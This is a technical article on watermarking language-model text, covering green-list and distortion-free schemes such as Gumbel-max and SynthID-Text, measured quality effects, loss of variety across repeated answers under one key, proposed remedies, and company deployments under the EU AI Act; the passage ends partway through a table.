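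Picking the best of four answers would improve an unwatermarked model too, so the result doesn't show that the watermark no longer did any harm. The method also takes several times as much computation for each answer, and it favors answers that the reward model scores highly, which can make repeated answers to one prompt more alike. Verma and colleagues acknowledge a loss of variety among the candidates for a single prompt, though they found none across the dataset as a whole.

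### Why perplexity can miss the damage

Early work on watermarks mostly judged quality by perplexity, the effective number of options at each step according to a language model. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, but a single token may cause the harm. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal 95% of the time, and a watermark makes it start with the alternative, which has a 5% chance. If the answer has 200 tokens and the rest are as predictable as in a refusal, its perplexity is only about 1.5% higher.

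The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. Ajith and colleagues chose the settings that harmed perplexity least, but their models still lost accuracy. Verma and colleagues found that choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity, rather than the one with the highest reward, worked no better than picking at random.

### Which deployed systems use something else

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would carry a watermark, many people objected that it would make the output worse, especially code, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026). *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes the writer John Gruber, who called any sacrifice of quality for this purpose unacceptable. Some explanations of the watermark described something close to a green list. A United Nations University commentary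 inferred one from the published research but noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed it. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) showed readers a key that "favors" certain words.

The large companies that have described their text watermarks use other methods. Google's Gemini has used SynthID-Text since 2024, and Claude uses a version of it that Anthropic says does not change the odds. OpenAI is introducing its own watermark, textGrain, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, starting in the European Union, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, classify textGrain as unbiased, although it resembles a green list in dividing the vocabulary into blocks. Mistral bases its watermark on Gumbel-max sampling, according to its *Keyrings and TextOrca*.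 So does vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, according to Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz (2026) in *Watermarking in vLLM*.

The losses measured for green lists therefore don't carry over to these products. But outsiders can't fully check what the products do, because SynthID-Text also has a setting that strengthens the signal by changing the odds, and Anthropic hasn't published its parameters. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test for green-list watermarks on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and never detected one. The same test also missed a SynthID-Text watermark that Desyatirikov had added to an open model with a small code change, so the negative results on Claude are inconclusive.

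## Watermarks that keep the odds of each answer unchanged

A green list marks a text by raising the model's probabilities for some words. A distortion-free watermark instead uses a key to produce the random draws that select the words. Averaged over keys, every possible answer keeps the probability it would have had without a watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the words in a text match the draws that the key produces.

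### Gumbel-max sampling

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls working out such a scheme, now called Gumbel-max, at OpenAI in the fall of 2022. He believes it was the first proposal for watermarking a language model. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule and the proof that it preserves the odds.

For each candidate for the next token, a function takes the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate, and returns a number R between 0 and 1. The same inputs always give the same R, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. The sampler picks the candidate with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate.

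Because R is less than 1, raising it to a high power makes it much smaller, which puts unlikely words at a disadvantage. In the weather sentence, the exponent is 1.25 for "overcast" and 5 for "grey". If "overcast" gets an R of 0.5 and "grey" gets 0.9, the results are 0.42 and 0.59, so the sampler chooses "grey". If "overcast" gets 0.7 instead, "grey" needs more than 0.91 to be chosen.

To prove that each token wins with probability p, let Z = −ln(R)/p. The token with the largest R^(1/p) is the one with the smallest Z. When R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Z follows an exponential distribution with rate p, the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens p times per minute on average. Token i wins if its event happens at some time z and no other token's event has happened yet. The chance that token j's event hasn't happened by time z is exp(−p_j z),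 so

P(i wins) = ∫₀^∞ p_i exp(−p_i z) × Π_{j≠i} exp(−p_j z) dz = ∫₀^∞ p_i exp(−z) dz = p_i

The exponents add up to −z because the probabilities sum to 1.

The winning token tends to have a high R, so the detector recomputes R for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R). This requires the key but not the model or the prompt. In ordinary text, each token adds 1 to the score on average. In watermarked text, the average is still 1 for a token that the model was certain of, but it rises to 1.5 for a token with a probability of 50% and 2.28 for one with 20%. A text made of 200 choices like the one in the weather sentence would score about 275 instead of 200, which is more than five standard deviations above chance.

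### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text achieves the same goal with a different method. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) published it in *Nature* as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. As *MirrorMark* (2026) describes it, the sampler draws many candidates for the next token from the model's distribution, so a likely word usually appears among them many times. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher keyed score in each pair advances to the next round. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

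In the common version, the key gives each token a score of 0 or 1 in each round, as if by a coin flip, and the sampler breaks ties at random. A tournament of 31 rounds would need 2³¹, or about 2 billion, candidates for every token. In practice, software skips the drawing and computes the effect of each round on the probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula:

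q_i = p_i (1 + g_i − r), where r = Σ_j p_j g_j

Here p_i and q_i are the token's probabilities before and after the round, g_i is its score, and r is the total probability of all tokens that scored 1.

For the weather sentence, there are four equally likely patterns of scores:

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | r | "Overcast" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 96% |
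| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

When "grey" has the higher score, "overcast" wins only if both candidates are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. When "overcast" has the higher score, it loses only if both candidates are "grey", which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so it wins 96% of the time. The average of 64% and 96% is 80%, so "overcast" gains or loses 16 percentage points and the two cases cancel. Under a green list with a boost of 2, it gained 17 points or lost 45.

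The same holds for any vocabulary. Each score averages one half, as does r, so g_i − r averages zero and q_i averages p_i. Each further round uses new scores and also leaves the average unchanged.

This works only when each match has two candidates. With three, the four figures would be 51%, 99%, 80% and 80%, which average 78%, so the watermark would be biased.

Each round also leaves less room for the next to change the probabilities. If "overcast" has reached 96%, another round can raise it only to 99.8%. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that later rounds add less to the signal for this reason, and that SynthID-Text's detector can give them less weight. After 30 rounds, one of the two words will usually have almost all the probability under a given key, even though the average over keys is still 80/20.

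### What the guarantee covers

Sander and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. The first, single-token non-distortion, requires that each token's probability, averaged over the random numbers a key might supply, equal the model's own. Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament both satisfy it. The second, single-sequence non-distortion, applies to whole answers. For every prompt x and every answer y, it requires that

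average over keys k of P(y | x, k) = p(y | x)

where P is the probability of the answer with the watermark and p is its probability without one.

A watermarked sampler can keep the odds of each word unchanged but still change the odds of whole texts, because the keyed numbers depend only on the key and the last few tokens. Suppose the sampler uses the last three words, and a story contains "was cold and" twice, each time with an 80% chance that the next word is "overcast" and a 20% chance that it is "grey". Without a watermark, the story would say "overcast" both times with a probability of 64%, "grey" both times with 4%, and one of each with 32%. With the watermark, the second occurrence gets the same numbers as the first, so the sampler picks the same word again. The story says "overcast" twice with a probability of 80% and "grey" twice with 20%. Each choice considered separately still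 has the right odds, but the story never uses both words.

This kind of repetition can also trap the sampler in a loop, because a repeated phrase leads to the same next word, which extends the repetition.

The remedy is to mask repeated contexts. The sampler keeps a list of the word windows it has already used in the answer and makes an ordinary random draw whenever one comes up again. Every watermarked draw then uses new numbers, so the probability of the whole answer, averaged over keys, is the product of the model's own token probabilities. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates this theorem and applies the masking. Sander and colleagues left masking out of most of their tests because windows of three or more tokens rarely repeat within an answer. Separate answers to the same prompt can still be correlated, because they start from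 the same context and the masking only covers repeats within one answer.

The watermark is guaranteed to preserve the odds as they stand after temperature and truncation. If a low temperature has cut the probability of "grey" from 20% to 6%, the watermark keeps it at 6%.

These watermarks keep the odds unchanged only on average over keys. In a long and varied text, the biases from a single key mostly cancel out, because nearly every window is new and gets its own random numbers. They don't cancel out when many answers share the same window, as happens at the start of a chatbot's replies.

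John Gruber, a critic of Claude's watermark quoted in the comments under Aaronson's post, doubted that word choice could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that there was never a single original text for the watermark to alter. Almost any output is already a random pick from an enormous number of possible texts, which Aaronson considers about equally good. The proof holds even if they aren't equally good. If "grey" were the worse word, a distortion-free watermark still wouldn't make it more common.

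### Where the watermark has little to act on

A watermark applied through the random draw of tokens is detectable only if the model is uncertain about enough of them. If a model gives one token a probability of 99.9% at each of 200 steps, and a single alternative the other 0.1%, the Gumbel-max score is expected to be only a tenth of a standard deviation above chance. Anthropic gives the example of the phrase "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", after which the next word has to be "Mathematica". Proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark, since nearly all the words are the user's own and only the corrections can carry the mark.

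Anthropic expects less watermarking in code than in some other kinds of text, because code often has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of randomness, since a programmer can choose variable names and spacing, or write a + b as b + a. Both can be true of a long program, because weak signals from individual tokens add up.

Anthropic also writes that the watermark isn't applied where a different word would be factually wrong or break a program. This is true only when the model is sure of the right word. The sampler uses only probabilities, so if a model gives the correct date a 60% probability and a wrong one 40%, the keyed draw still picks between them. The wrong date would appear 40% of the time with or without the watermark, so the watermark doesn't make such errors more common on average, but it can affect which answers contain them.

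Lower temperatures weaken the signal. For the weather sentence, T = 0.5 cuts the average excess score per token by about half, from 0.38 to 0.18. Greedy decoding removes the signal because it involves no random draw. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short answers. In a test with answers that averaged 150 tokens, the TextSeal detector caught 63.3% of the watermarked ones at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

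### The Gemini experiment

If the proof holds and the software implements it correctly, the watermark can't lower the average quality of a single answer across keys. Experiments are still useful for finding programming mistakes and measuring the effects of a particular key.

In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues had a watermarked model answer part of the live traffic of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its responses and on those of the unwatermarked model. Across about 20 million responses, they found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the Gemini result applies to SynthID-Text's quality-preserving mode, not the one that changes the odds.

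A test this large can detect a very small change in the average. If each version gave 10 million of the responses and 1% of them got a thumbs-up, an observed drop from 1% to 0.99% would be statistically significant. A watermark that made most answers slightly worse would probably have shown up, provided that users noticed and rated the answers accordingly.

Comparing thumbs-down clicks could miss rare failures. Suppose the watermark ruined one answer in 10,000, and one in ten users who got a ruined answer clicked thumbs-down. Among 10 million watermarked answers, 1,000 would be ruined, but they would add only 100 clicks. If users ordinarily click thumbs-down on 1% of answers, each group would have about 100,000 clicks, and the two totals would often differ by several hundred by chance.

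Users also can't mark down an error they don't notice, such as a wrong date in a fluent paragraph, so the Gemini experiment is weak evidence about accuracy. It provides almost no evidence about how much answers differ from each other, because each user rates only the answer they see. It is strong evidence about users' average satisfaction with single answers.

### TextSeal's ratings and benchmarks

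Sander and colleagues at Meta ran a more detailed evaluation of TextSeal, a version of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys so that repeated answers can differ. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 6,000 questions with and without the watermark, 2,000 in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three native-level speakers judged each pair of answers without knowing which one had the watermark, and the majority's judgment counted.

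The two answers tied in 4,737 pairs, or 79%. The watermarked answer won 643 times and the unwatermarked answer 620 times. In English, the unwatermarked answers did slightly better, with 146 wins to 124, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Sander and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen size, here 5 percentage points of all pairs. The data ruled out such a gap overall and in every language except Arabic, where the result fell just short. Five points is a generous margin when most pairs are ties, since it would allow one version to win about 62% of the pairs that had a winner. But the overall 90% confidence interval was much narrower, from 0.6 points against the watermark to 1.4 points in its favor.

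The model averaged 240 tokens of reasoning before its answers with the watermark and 207 without it. Sander and colleagues think random sampling probably explains the difference. However, the average rose in all five languages, and if each were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would move in the same direction only 1 time in 16. This is weak evidence of a real effect at most, but a direct test would be worthwhile. Refusals and answers in the wrong script were about as common with the watermark as without it.

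The benchmark tests used a different model, Qwen 3.5-27B, at two temperatures. The average accuracy on 12 sets of questions, in percent, was:

| Subject | T = 0.6, no watermark | T = 0.6, watermark | T = 1, no watermark | T = 1, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.7 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| Code | 73.6 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| Knowledge | 38.5 | 39.2 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Common sense | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
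| All 12 sets | 70.6 | 70.6 | 69.3 | 69.1 |

Only code shows a consistent loss. Most of it comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one, or six more failures each time. In the problems the model failed only with the watermark, it used a type label such as "List" but left out the line that imports it.

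Sander and colleagues reran some of the benchmarks with other seeds and keys and found that the differences fell within the variation these changes caused. The loss may therefore be noise, but it could also be the effect of one key. The model either writes or omits the import line near the start of each program, often after nearly the same tokens, so a key could lead to the same choice in many problems. This would be the same mechanism that Ajith and colleagues found with "Answer:". Another key might make the import line more common and raise the score. A company could check for this effect by testing its actual key on short, formulaic tasks before release.

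Anthropic reports that the watermark had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests, but its announcement gives no figures and doesn't describe the tests. Anthropic also cites Google's two studies, which tested Google's settings and keys on Google's models.

### Why companies now watermark text

The technique was ready years before most companies used it. Willison (2024), commenting on a *Wall Street Journal* report, noted that OpenAI had kept working prototypes unreleased for a couple of years. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike the watermark and switch to a competitor without one.

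Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, according to Opper's *EU AI Act Article 50*. The Article 50 obligations took effect on August 2, 2026, shortly after the European Commission published its guidelines on them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Systems already on the market by then had until December 2, according to Opper.

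Companies can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the first draft called for several layers of marking instead of a single technique. The final code had about 190 signatories when Anthropic announced its watermark.

A study that the European Commission (2026) released in May found existing techniques for marking text promising. It assessed them by how well they identify AI text, survive editing, work across different uses, allow others to check the mark, and fit into a common detection system. None of these criteria concerns the quality or variety of the text, so a biased watermark could meet all of them. Companies still have a reason to avoid one, because their customers would notice worse answers.

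Anthropic first disclosed its watermarking plans in a help article on August 10, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026), and explained the method four days later. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit watermarking to one region. Users can't turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

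Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to Claude Opus 3. It warns that text from six of the older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the default temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic began removing those settings with Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after all six. Its watermark detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for some companies that have to check their own output.

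Google tightly restricts who can run the detector for Gemini's watermark, as Aaronson complains. Meta has published the code for TextSeal as research, but that doesn't show that Meta watermarks the text of its own products.

OpenAI announced textGrain on October 5, 2026, and planned to introduce it in the EU over the following weeks (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). Developers anywhere who use OpenAI's models in their own products can opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Slashdot, quoting The Verge, reports OpenAI's claim that the method "matched or exceeded" alternatives such as SynthID-Text. But OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access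 to its detector first.

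## Repeated answers under one watermark key

A distortion-free watermark is guaranteed to leave the probability of any single answer unchanged when averaged over keys. But the systems in use apply one key to many answers, and the guarantee doesn't cover how much those answers differ. The key and the preceding tokens set the seed for each draw (Raschka, 2026), so a model that reaches the same point in the same text again gets the same "random" numbers.

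In the weather sentence, two independent draws agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Gumbel-max draws with one key always agree. A user who asks ten times gets the same word every time, which would happen 11% of the time without a watermark.

To preserve variety as well, a watermark must meet a stronger condition, which Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, call K-sample distortion-freeness. For K answers y₁ to y_K to a prompt x, it requires that

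average over keys k of P(y₁, …, y_K | x, k) = p(y₁ | x) × … × p(y_K | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of getting those answers in K independent draws from the unwatermarked model. Setting K = 1 gives the guarantee for single answers.

SynthID-Text's tournament leaves a little randomness in each draw. Two answers under the same key agree on the weather word 71% of the time on average after one round, and about 98% of the time after 30 rounds. With a green list that covers half the vocabulary and a boost of 2, they agree 71% of the time. For this word, the green list distorts the odds of a single answer but preserves much more variety between answers than the two watermarks that don't distort those odds.

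### Why a key reduces variety

Some loss of variety is hard to avoid. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, prove that a distortion-free watermark cannot raise the expected entropy of the next-token distribution under a key. Let q_k be the distribution under key k. The average of q_k over keys is the model's own distribution p. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of distributions is at least as spread out as its components are on average. Therefore

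H(p) = H(average of q_k) ≥ average of H(q_k)

One tournament round raises the weather sentence's entropy from 0.50 nats to 0.65 if "grey" has the higher score, lowers it to 0.17 if "overcast" does, and leaves it unchanged if they tie. The average across keys is 0.46. Under Gumbel-max, the entropy is zero for every key, so the sentence varies only when the key changes.

The theorem doesn't set a minimum loss of variety. A watermark that barely changed the odds under each key would lose very little, but it would also be hard to detect. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) treats watermark design as an optimization problem, where the goal is to make the text as detectable as possible without exceeding a limit on distortion. The limit can apply under every key, as in the paper's account of the green list, or only to the average over keys, as in Gumbel-max.

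When the limit applies only to the average, the most detectable watermark is provably deterministic, so the same prompt and key always produce the same text. Any randomness left in the draw would sometimes result in a token with a lower keyed score, which would weaken the signal, and a limit on the average gives the designer no reason to accept that.

To measure the effect, Gloaguen and colleagues sampled 100 answers of 200 tokens each from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 100 questions asking for simple explanations. They compared watermarks at settings where the detector caught 95% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts. They measured repetition between answers with self-BLEU and quality with perplexity under a larger model.

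At equal detectability, watermarks with better text quality tended to produce less diverse answers. Gumbel-max and a new scheme that limits only the average perplexity had the best quality and the most repetition. Watermarks that limit the distortion under every key preserved more variety but had worse perplexity. This tradeoff is in the direction the proof predicts, but its size is uncertain because the comparison covers only a handful of schemes on one model and perplexity can miss serious damage to the text.

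### How much ten answers are worth

People who draw many answers often treat agreement among them as a sign of confidence. Guo and colleagues derive how much a watermark inflates that agreement when the answer depends on a single token:

P(two answers agree) = Σ π_a² + ρκ(1 − Σ π_a²)

π_a is the model's probability for answer a, so Σ π_a² is the probability that two independent draws agree. ρ is the probability that both answers reach the deciding token with the same keyed context and that neither has used this context before. κ is the probability that they then use the same keyed numbers, which is 1 when there is only one key. For the weather sentence with ρ = κ = 1, the formula gives 0.68 + 0.32 = 1.

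The same product determines how reliable a vote is. If K answers vote, the share of votes for any particular answer has a variance of

π_a(1 − π_a)/K × (1 + (K − 1)ρκ)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent answers. With K = 10 and ρκ = 1, the factor after it is 10, which cancels the division by K, so the ten answers give no more information than one. In general, K answers are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρκ) independent ones. If ρκ is only 0.1, ten answers are worth about five.

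This can make a vote less accurate even though no single answer gets worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. The majority of ten independent answers is right 73% of the time, if a coin flip breaks ties. Ten answers that always agree are right 60% of the time, the same as one answer. They are also unanimous whether they are right or wrong, so disagreement can no longer be used to spot a doubtful answer.

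The formula assumes that the odds at the deciding token are the same for both answers. If their earlier reasoning makes the odds different, the coupling is weaker. For example, if the odds are 80/20 for one answer and 60/40 for the other, independent draws would agree 56% of the time. If both draws use the same Gumbel-max numbers, a bound in *SOLO* implies that they would agree at least 67% of the time.

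### How templates bring answers back together

Long answers to the same prompt can eventually diverge. By default, vLLM uses the last four tokens of the answer as the context for its keyed numbers. All answers to a prompt begin with the same empty context and the same odds, so they start with the same token and continue identically until a four-token context repeats within the answer. Masking then replaces the keyed draw with an ordinary random one, and different answers may get different tokens. A short answer usually ends before this happens.

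Answers that have diverged can later use the same keyed numbers again. Suppose ten answers reason about the weather in different ways, but the prompt tells the model to end with the line "Final answer: the weather is". After this line, the last four tokens, which form the context for the next draw, are the same in every answer, so that draw uses the same keyed numbers in all ten. Guo and colleagues call such a fixed phrase a template funnel. It has this effect regardless of the earlier text if the phrase is at least as long as the context and the answer hasn't already used that context.

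Two simple fixes don't help much. Adding a random string to each prompt can change the model's probabilities, but the string isn't part of the answer, so the keyed numbers stay the same. Starting each answer with a few ordinary random draws makes the answers diverge early, but the template later brings them back to the same context.

Longer contexts reduce the problem without removing it. Guo and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement expected between independent answers was lost under the watermark. On trivia questions with only a one-token label before the answer, the loss was 44% with a context of two tokens, 28% with four and 9% with eight. Some coupling remained even with a one-token label, because the answers had often reached their conclusion through the same phrases. With a context of eight tokens, labels long enough to fill that context raised the loss to 15–19%.

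Shared templates also affect the detector. It looks up the same keyed numbers for the same phrases, so one key can raise or lower the scores of all unwatermarked answers that contain those phrases. In tests on mathematics problems, a threshold that should have flagged 1% of unwatermarked answers flagged between 0.28% and 6.68%, depending on the key, the answer format and the watermark.

### Tests of vLLM's watermark

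vLLM doesn't watermark every model it runs. But if an operator turns the feature on, it applies to every request that doesn't opt out. Guo and colleagues tested the default settings in version 0.30 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, at a temperature of 1. They drew ten answers to each of 600 trivia questions from a set called TriviaQA and 600 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and repeated this with three keys.

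They asked for the trivia answers in three formats: a short answer alone, reasoning followed by an answer, and JSON, a data format with named fields. The mathematics solutions were either plain text or JSON. To check whether agreement still indicated confidence, they calculated how often a question that the majority got right had a larger vote share than one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. In the table, each cell gives the percentage without the watermark and then with it:

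| Task | All ten answers identical | Majority answer correct | Vote share predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36 → 100 | 57.1 → 54.7 | 83 → 50 |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2 → 88 | 63.5 → 59.4 | 87 → 52 |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0 → 99 | 59.3 → 54.4 | 85 → 50 |
| GSM8K, plain text | 0 → 8 | 92.8 → 90.7 | 89 → 82 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0 → 23 | 92.8 → 88.3 | 91 → 76 |

For short trivia answers, 99.9% of sets contained only identical answers. Because nearly every vote was unanimous, the vote share no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ministral-3-8B, a small model from Mistral, gave almost the same result, with the share of identical sets rising from 5% to 99.6%.

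The effects were milder on GSM8K. Mathematics solutions are longer, so contexts repeat and the answers diverge. The reasoning also often determines the result before the model writes the final line, so the last draw has little effect. The JSON format made the coupling stronger on the same problems, as expected from the template argument.

vLLM has a stricter mode that also skips the watermark where the answer's context overlaps with the prompt. This restored normal variety for short trivia answers and nearly did so for plain mathematics solutions. With trivia questions in JSON, however, 91% of the sets were still identical. Adding a random string to each prompt left 81% of the short-answer sets identical.

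Guo and colleagues then used their own version of the watermark to test five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On trivia questions without the watermark, the majority answer from ten samples was on average 5.5 points more accurate than a single answer. With a fixed key, the majority answer was 6.1 points less accurate than the unwatermarked majority, so the benefit of voting was gone.

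Under the fixed key, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten fell by 8.2 points on average across all tasks, and by as much as 21.9 points on one task, so even a perfect checker would have found a correct answer for fewer questions. The answers also became more alike in wording. Pairs of answers shared 73% of their four-token runs under the fixed key, compared with 19% without a watermark.

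### Tests of SynthID-Text

The vLLM results don't apply directly to SynthID-Text, whose tournament leaves a little randomness in each draw. Guo and colleagues tested their own implementation, with 30 rounds and a context of four tokens, on the same five models. The averages relative to unwatermarked sampling, in percentage points except for the first row, were:

| Measure | SynthID-Text | Gumbel-max, fixed key |
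|---|---|---|
| Sets of ten identical answers (trivia, reasoning first) | 27.1% | 67.2% |
| Change in accuracy of the majority answer (trivia) | −3.7 | −6.1 |
| Change in how well semantic entropy predicts correctness (trivia) | −9.2 | −27.8 |
| Change in share of questions with a correct answer among ten (all tasks) | −4.4 | −8.2 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread across different meanings. High entropy usually indicates that the model is unsure, but if a watermark makes uncertain answers converge on one meaning, entropy is low and the uncertainty goes undetected. SynthID-Text did less harm than Gumbel-max on every measure in the table, but the harm was still substantial on trivia questions.

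In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri and colleagues write that they chose settings for SynthID-Text that preserve the odds of each single answer but cause "some reduction to inter-response diversity". They also describe a stronger form of masking that covers several answers. According to Guo and colleagues, the SynthID-Text team didn't use this masking because it makes the watermark harder to detect.

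### Remedies and their cost in detection

The most direct remedy is to extend masking across all the answers in a request by keeping one shared list of used contexts. No keyed number is then used twice, so the answers are exactly as independent as unwatermarked ones. However, this weakens the watermark signal, because answers to one prompt share many phrases. On the JSON mathematics problems, only 53% of the tokens that the detector scored in Qwen2.5-7B's answers still carried the watermark.

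Giving each of the ten answers its own key also makes them independent. Every token can then carry the watermark, but the detector has to try all ten keys, and each try adds a chance of a false alarm. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, the rate for each key must be about 0.1%, which raises the required score from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above chance. Choosing a key at random from a pool is simpler, but two answers sometimes get the same key.

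Sander and colleagues call TextSeal's random switching between two keys dual-key routing. If the sampler uses the second key with probability α at each token, two answers use the same key at a given point with probability

κ = α² + (1 − α)²

This is 0.82 at α = 0.1, the default in vLLM, and falls to its minimum of 0.5 at an even split (α = 0.5). Even at that minimum, any number of answers that reach the same template carry no more information than two independent answers.

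The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it calculates a score for each of the two keys and adds them, weighted by 1 − α and α. Compared with using one key, the expected excess score is multiplied by κ, but the random variation only by √κ. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to √κ of its one-key value, which is 91% at α = 0.1 and 71% at α = 0.5. Without further improvements to the detector, an even split between the keys requires about twice as much text to match the one-key ratio.

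On short trivia answers, dual-key routing left 69% of the sets identical at α = 0.1 and 59% at α = 0.5, compared with 36% without a watermark. Sander and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as restoring diversity, and report a better trade-off between diversity and detection than SynthID-Text's on explanations of 400 tokens. The two results are compatible because a long explanation involves many draws, and one different word can change the rest, while a short answer after a template may depend on a single draw.

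Guo and colleagues' method, SOLO, keeps the shared list of used contexts but makes contexts less likely to match. Each context consists of the last two tokens and two "anchor" tokens from further back, one from the ten tokens before those two and one from the twenty before that. Two contexts count as the same only if all four tokens match. This raised the share of scored tokens with a watermark from 53% to 68%.

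The detector must be able to find the same anchors after the text is edited. If anchors sat at fixed distances, inserting one word would shift them for many of the following tokens. SOLO instead applies a hash function to every token in each stretch and chooses the token with the lowest value as the anchor. A small edit usually doesn't change that choice. With SOLO, a single insertion or deletion removed the watermark from 5.9 tokens on average, compared with 27 for anchors at fixed distances.

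The table compares the methods. The middle columns show the theoretical result when all ten answers pass through the same template. The last column shows how many of Qwen2.5-7B's watermarked JSON solutions the detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That test didn't include dual-key routing.

| Method | κ | Worth of ten answers | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 1 | 1 | 51.6% |
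| Dual-key, α = 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.2 | – |
| Dual-key, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | – |
| Random key from a pool of 16 | 0.06 | 6.4 | 29.1% |
| Separate key for each of ten answers | 0 | 10 | 33.1% |
| Masking across answers | 0 | 10 | 28.6% |
| SOLO | 0 | 10 | 37.1% |

SOLO recovered only part of the detection lost by making the answers independent. It detected significantly more answers than separate keys in 21 of 26 combinations of model, task and format, and more than shared masking in 20. The advantage over separate keys depends partly on the size of the pool, because an application that draws only four answers would need only four keys, which would reduce detection less than ten would.

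These repairs change how much a second answer adds to the first, without necessarily making either answer better or worse. SOLO does this only within one request. If ten people send the same prompt separately, their answers can still be coupled, because the list of used contexts starts empty each time and the provider's key is the same. Guo and colleagues name sharing the list across requests as a next step, but a longer list would leave fewer new contexts to watermark.

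### Claude and Gemini

These experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't measure how much variety Claude or Gemini loses. The loss depends on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. If a model gives "overcast" a probability of 97%, two of its answers already match 94% of the time without a watermark, so a fixed key could remove only the disagreement in the other 6%. The loss also depends on the length of the context, the masking rules and the format of the answers.

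Whether the watermark makes repeated answers more alike matters most to developers, who are more likely than chatbot users to generate many answers and compare them. Anthropic's watermark covers text from supported models accessed through its API and cloud partners such as AWS. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect quality or content, which could be true of each answer on its own even if repeated answers became more alike.

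Testing this would require many answers to the same prompts from the same model, with and without the watermark. Outsiders can collect only watermarked answers from newer models, because Claude models released since August 2, 2026 have supported marking from launch. Anthropic and Google could run the full comparison and publish the results without revealing their keys.

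## When a choice between words is neutral

Most of the anger at Claude's watermark in August 2026 was about single words, not repeated answers. Anthropic had explained the method with its sentence about cold weather, adding that it usually matters little to the reader whether the next word is "overcast" or "grey". Several writers replied that such differences matter a great deal. The argument was hard to settle because people call a choice neutral for three reasons, none of which implies the others: the model gives both words a substantial probability, the words mean the same thing, or the reader doesn't care which one appears.

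### Six choices

| Choice | Are both likely? | Same meaning? | Does the reader care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overcast" or "grey" | Yes | Nearly | Seldom |
| "Bananas" or "pineapple" in a list of favorite fruits | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| "Respiratory failure" or "cessation of breathing" | Yes | No | A doctor would |
| A character's name in a story | Yes, among many | No | Seldom |
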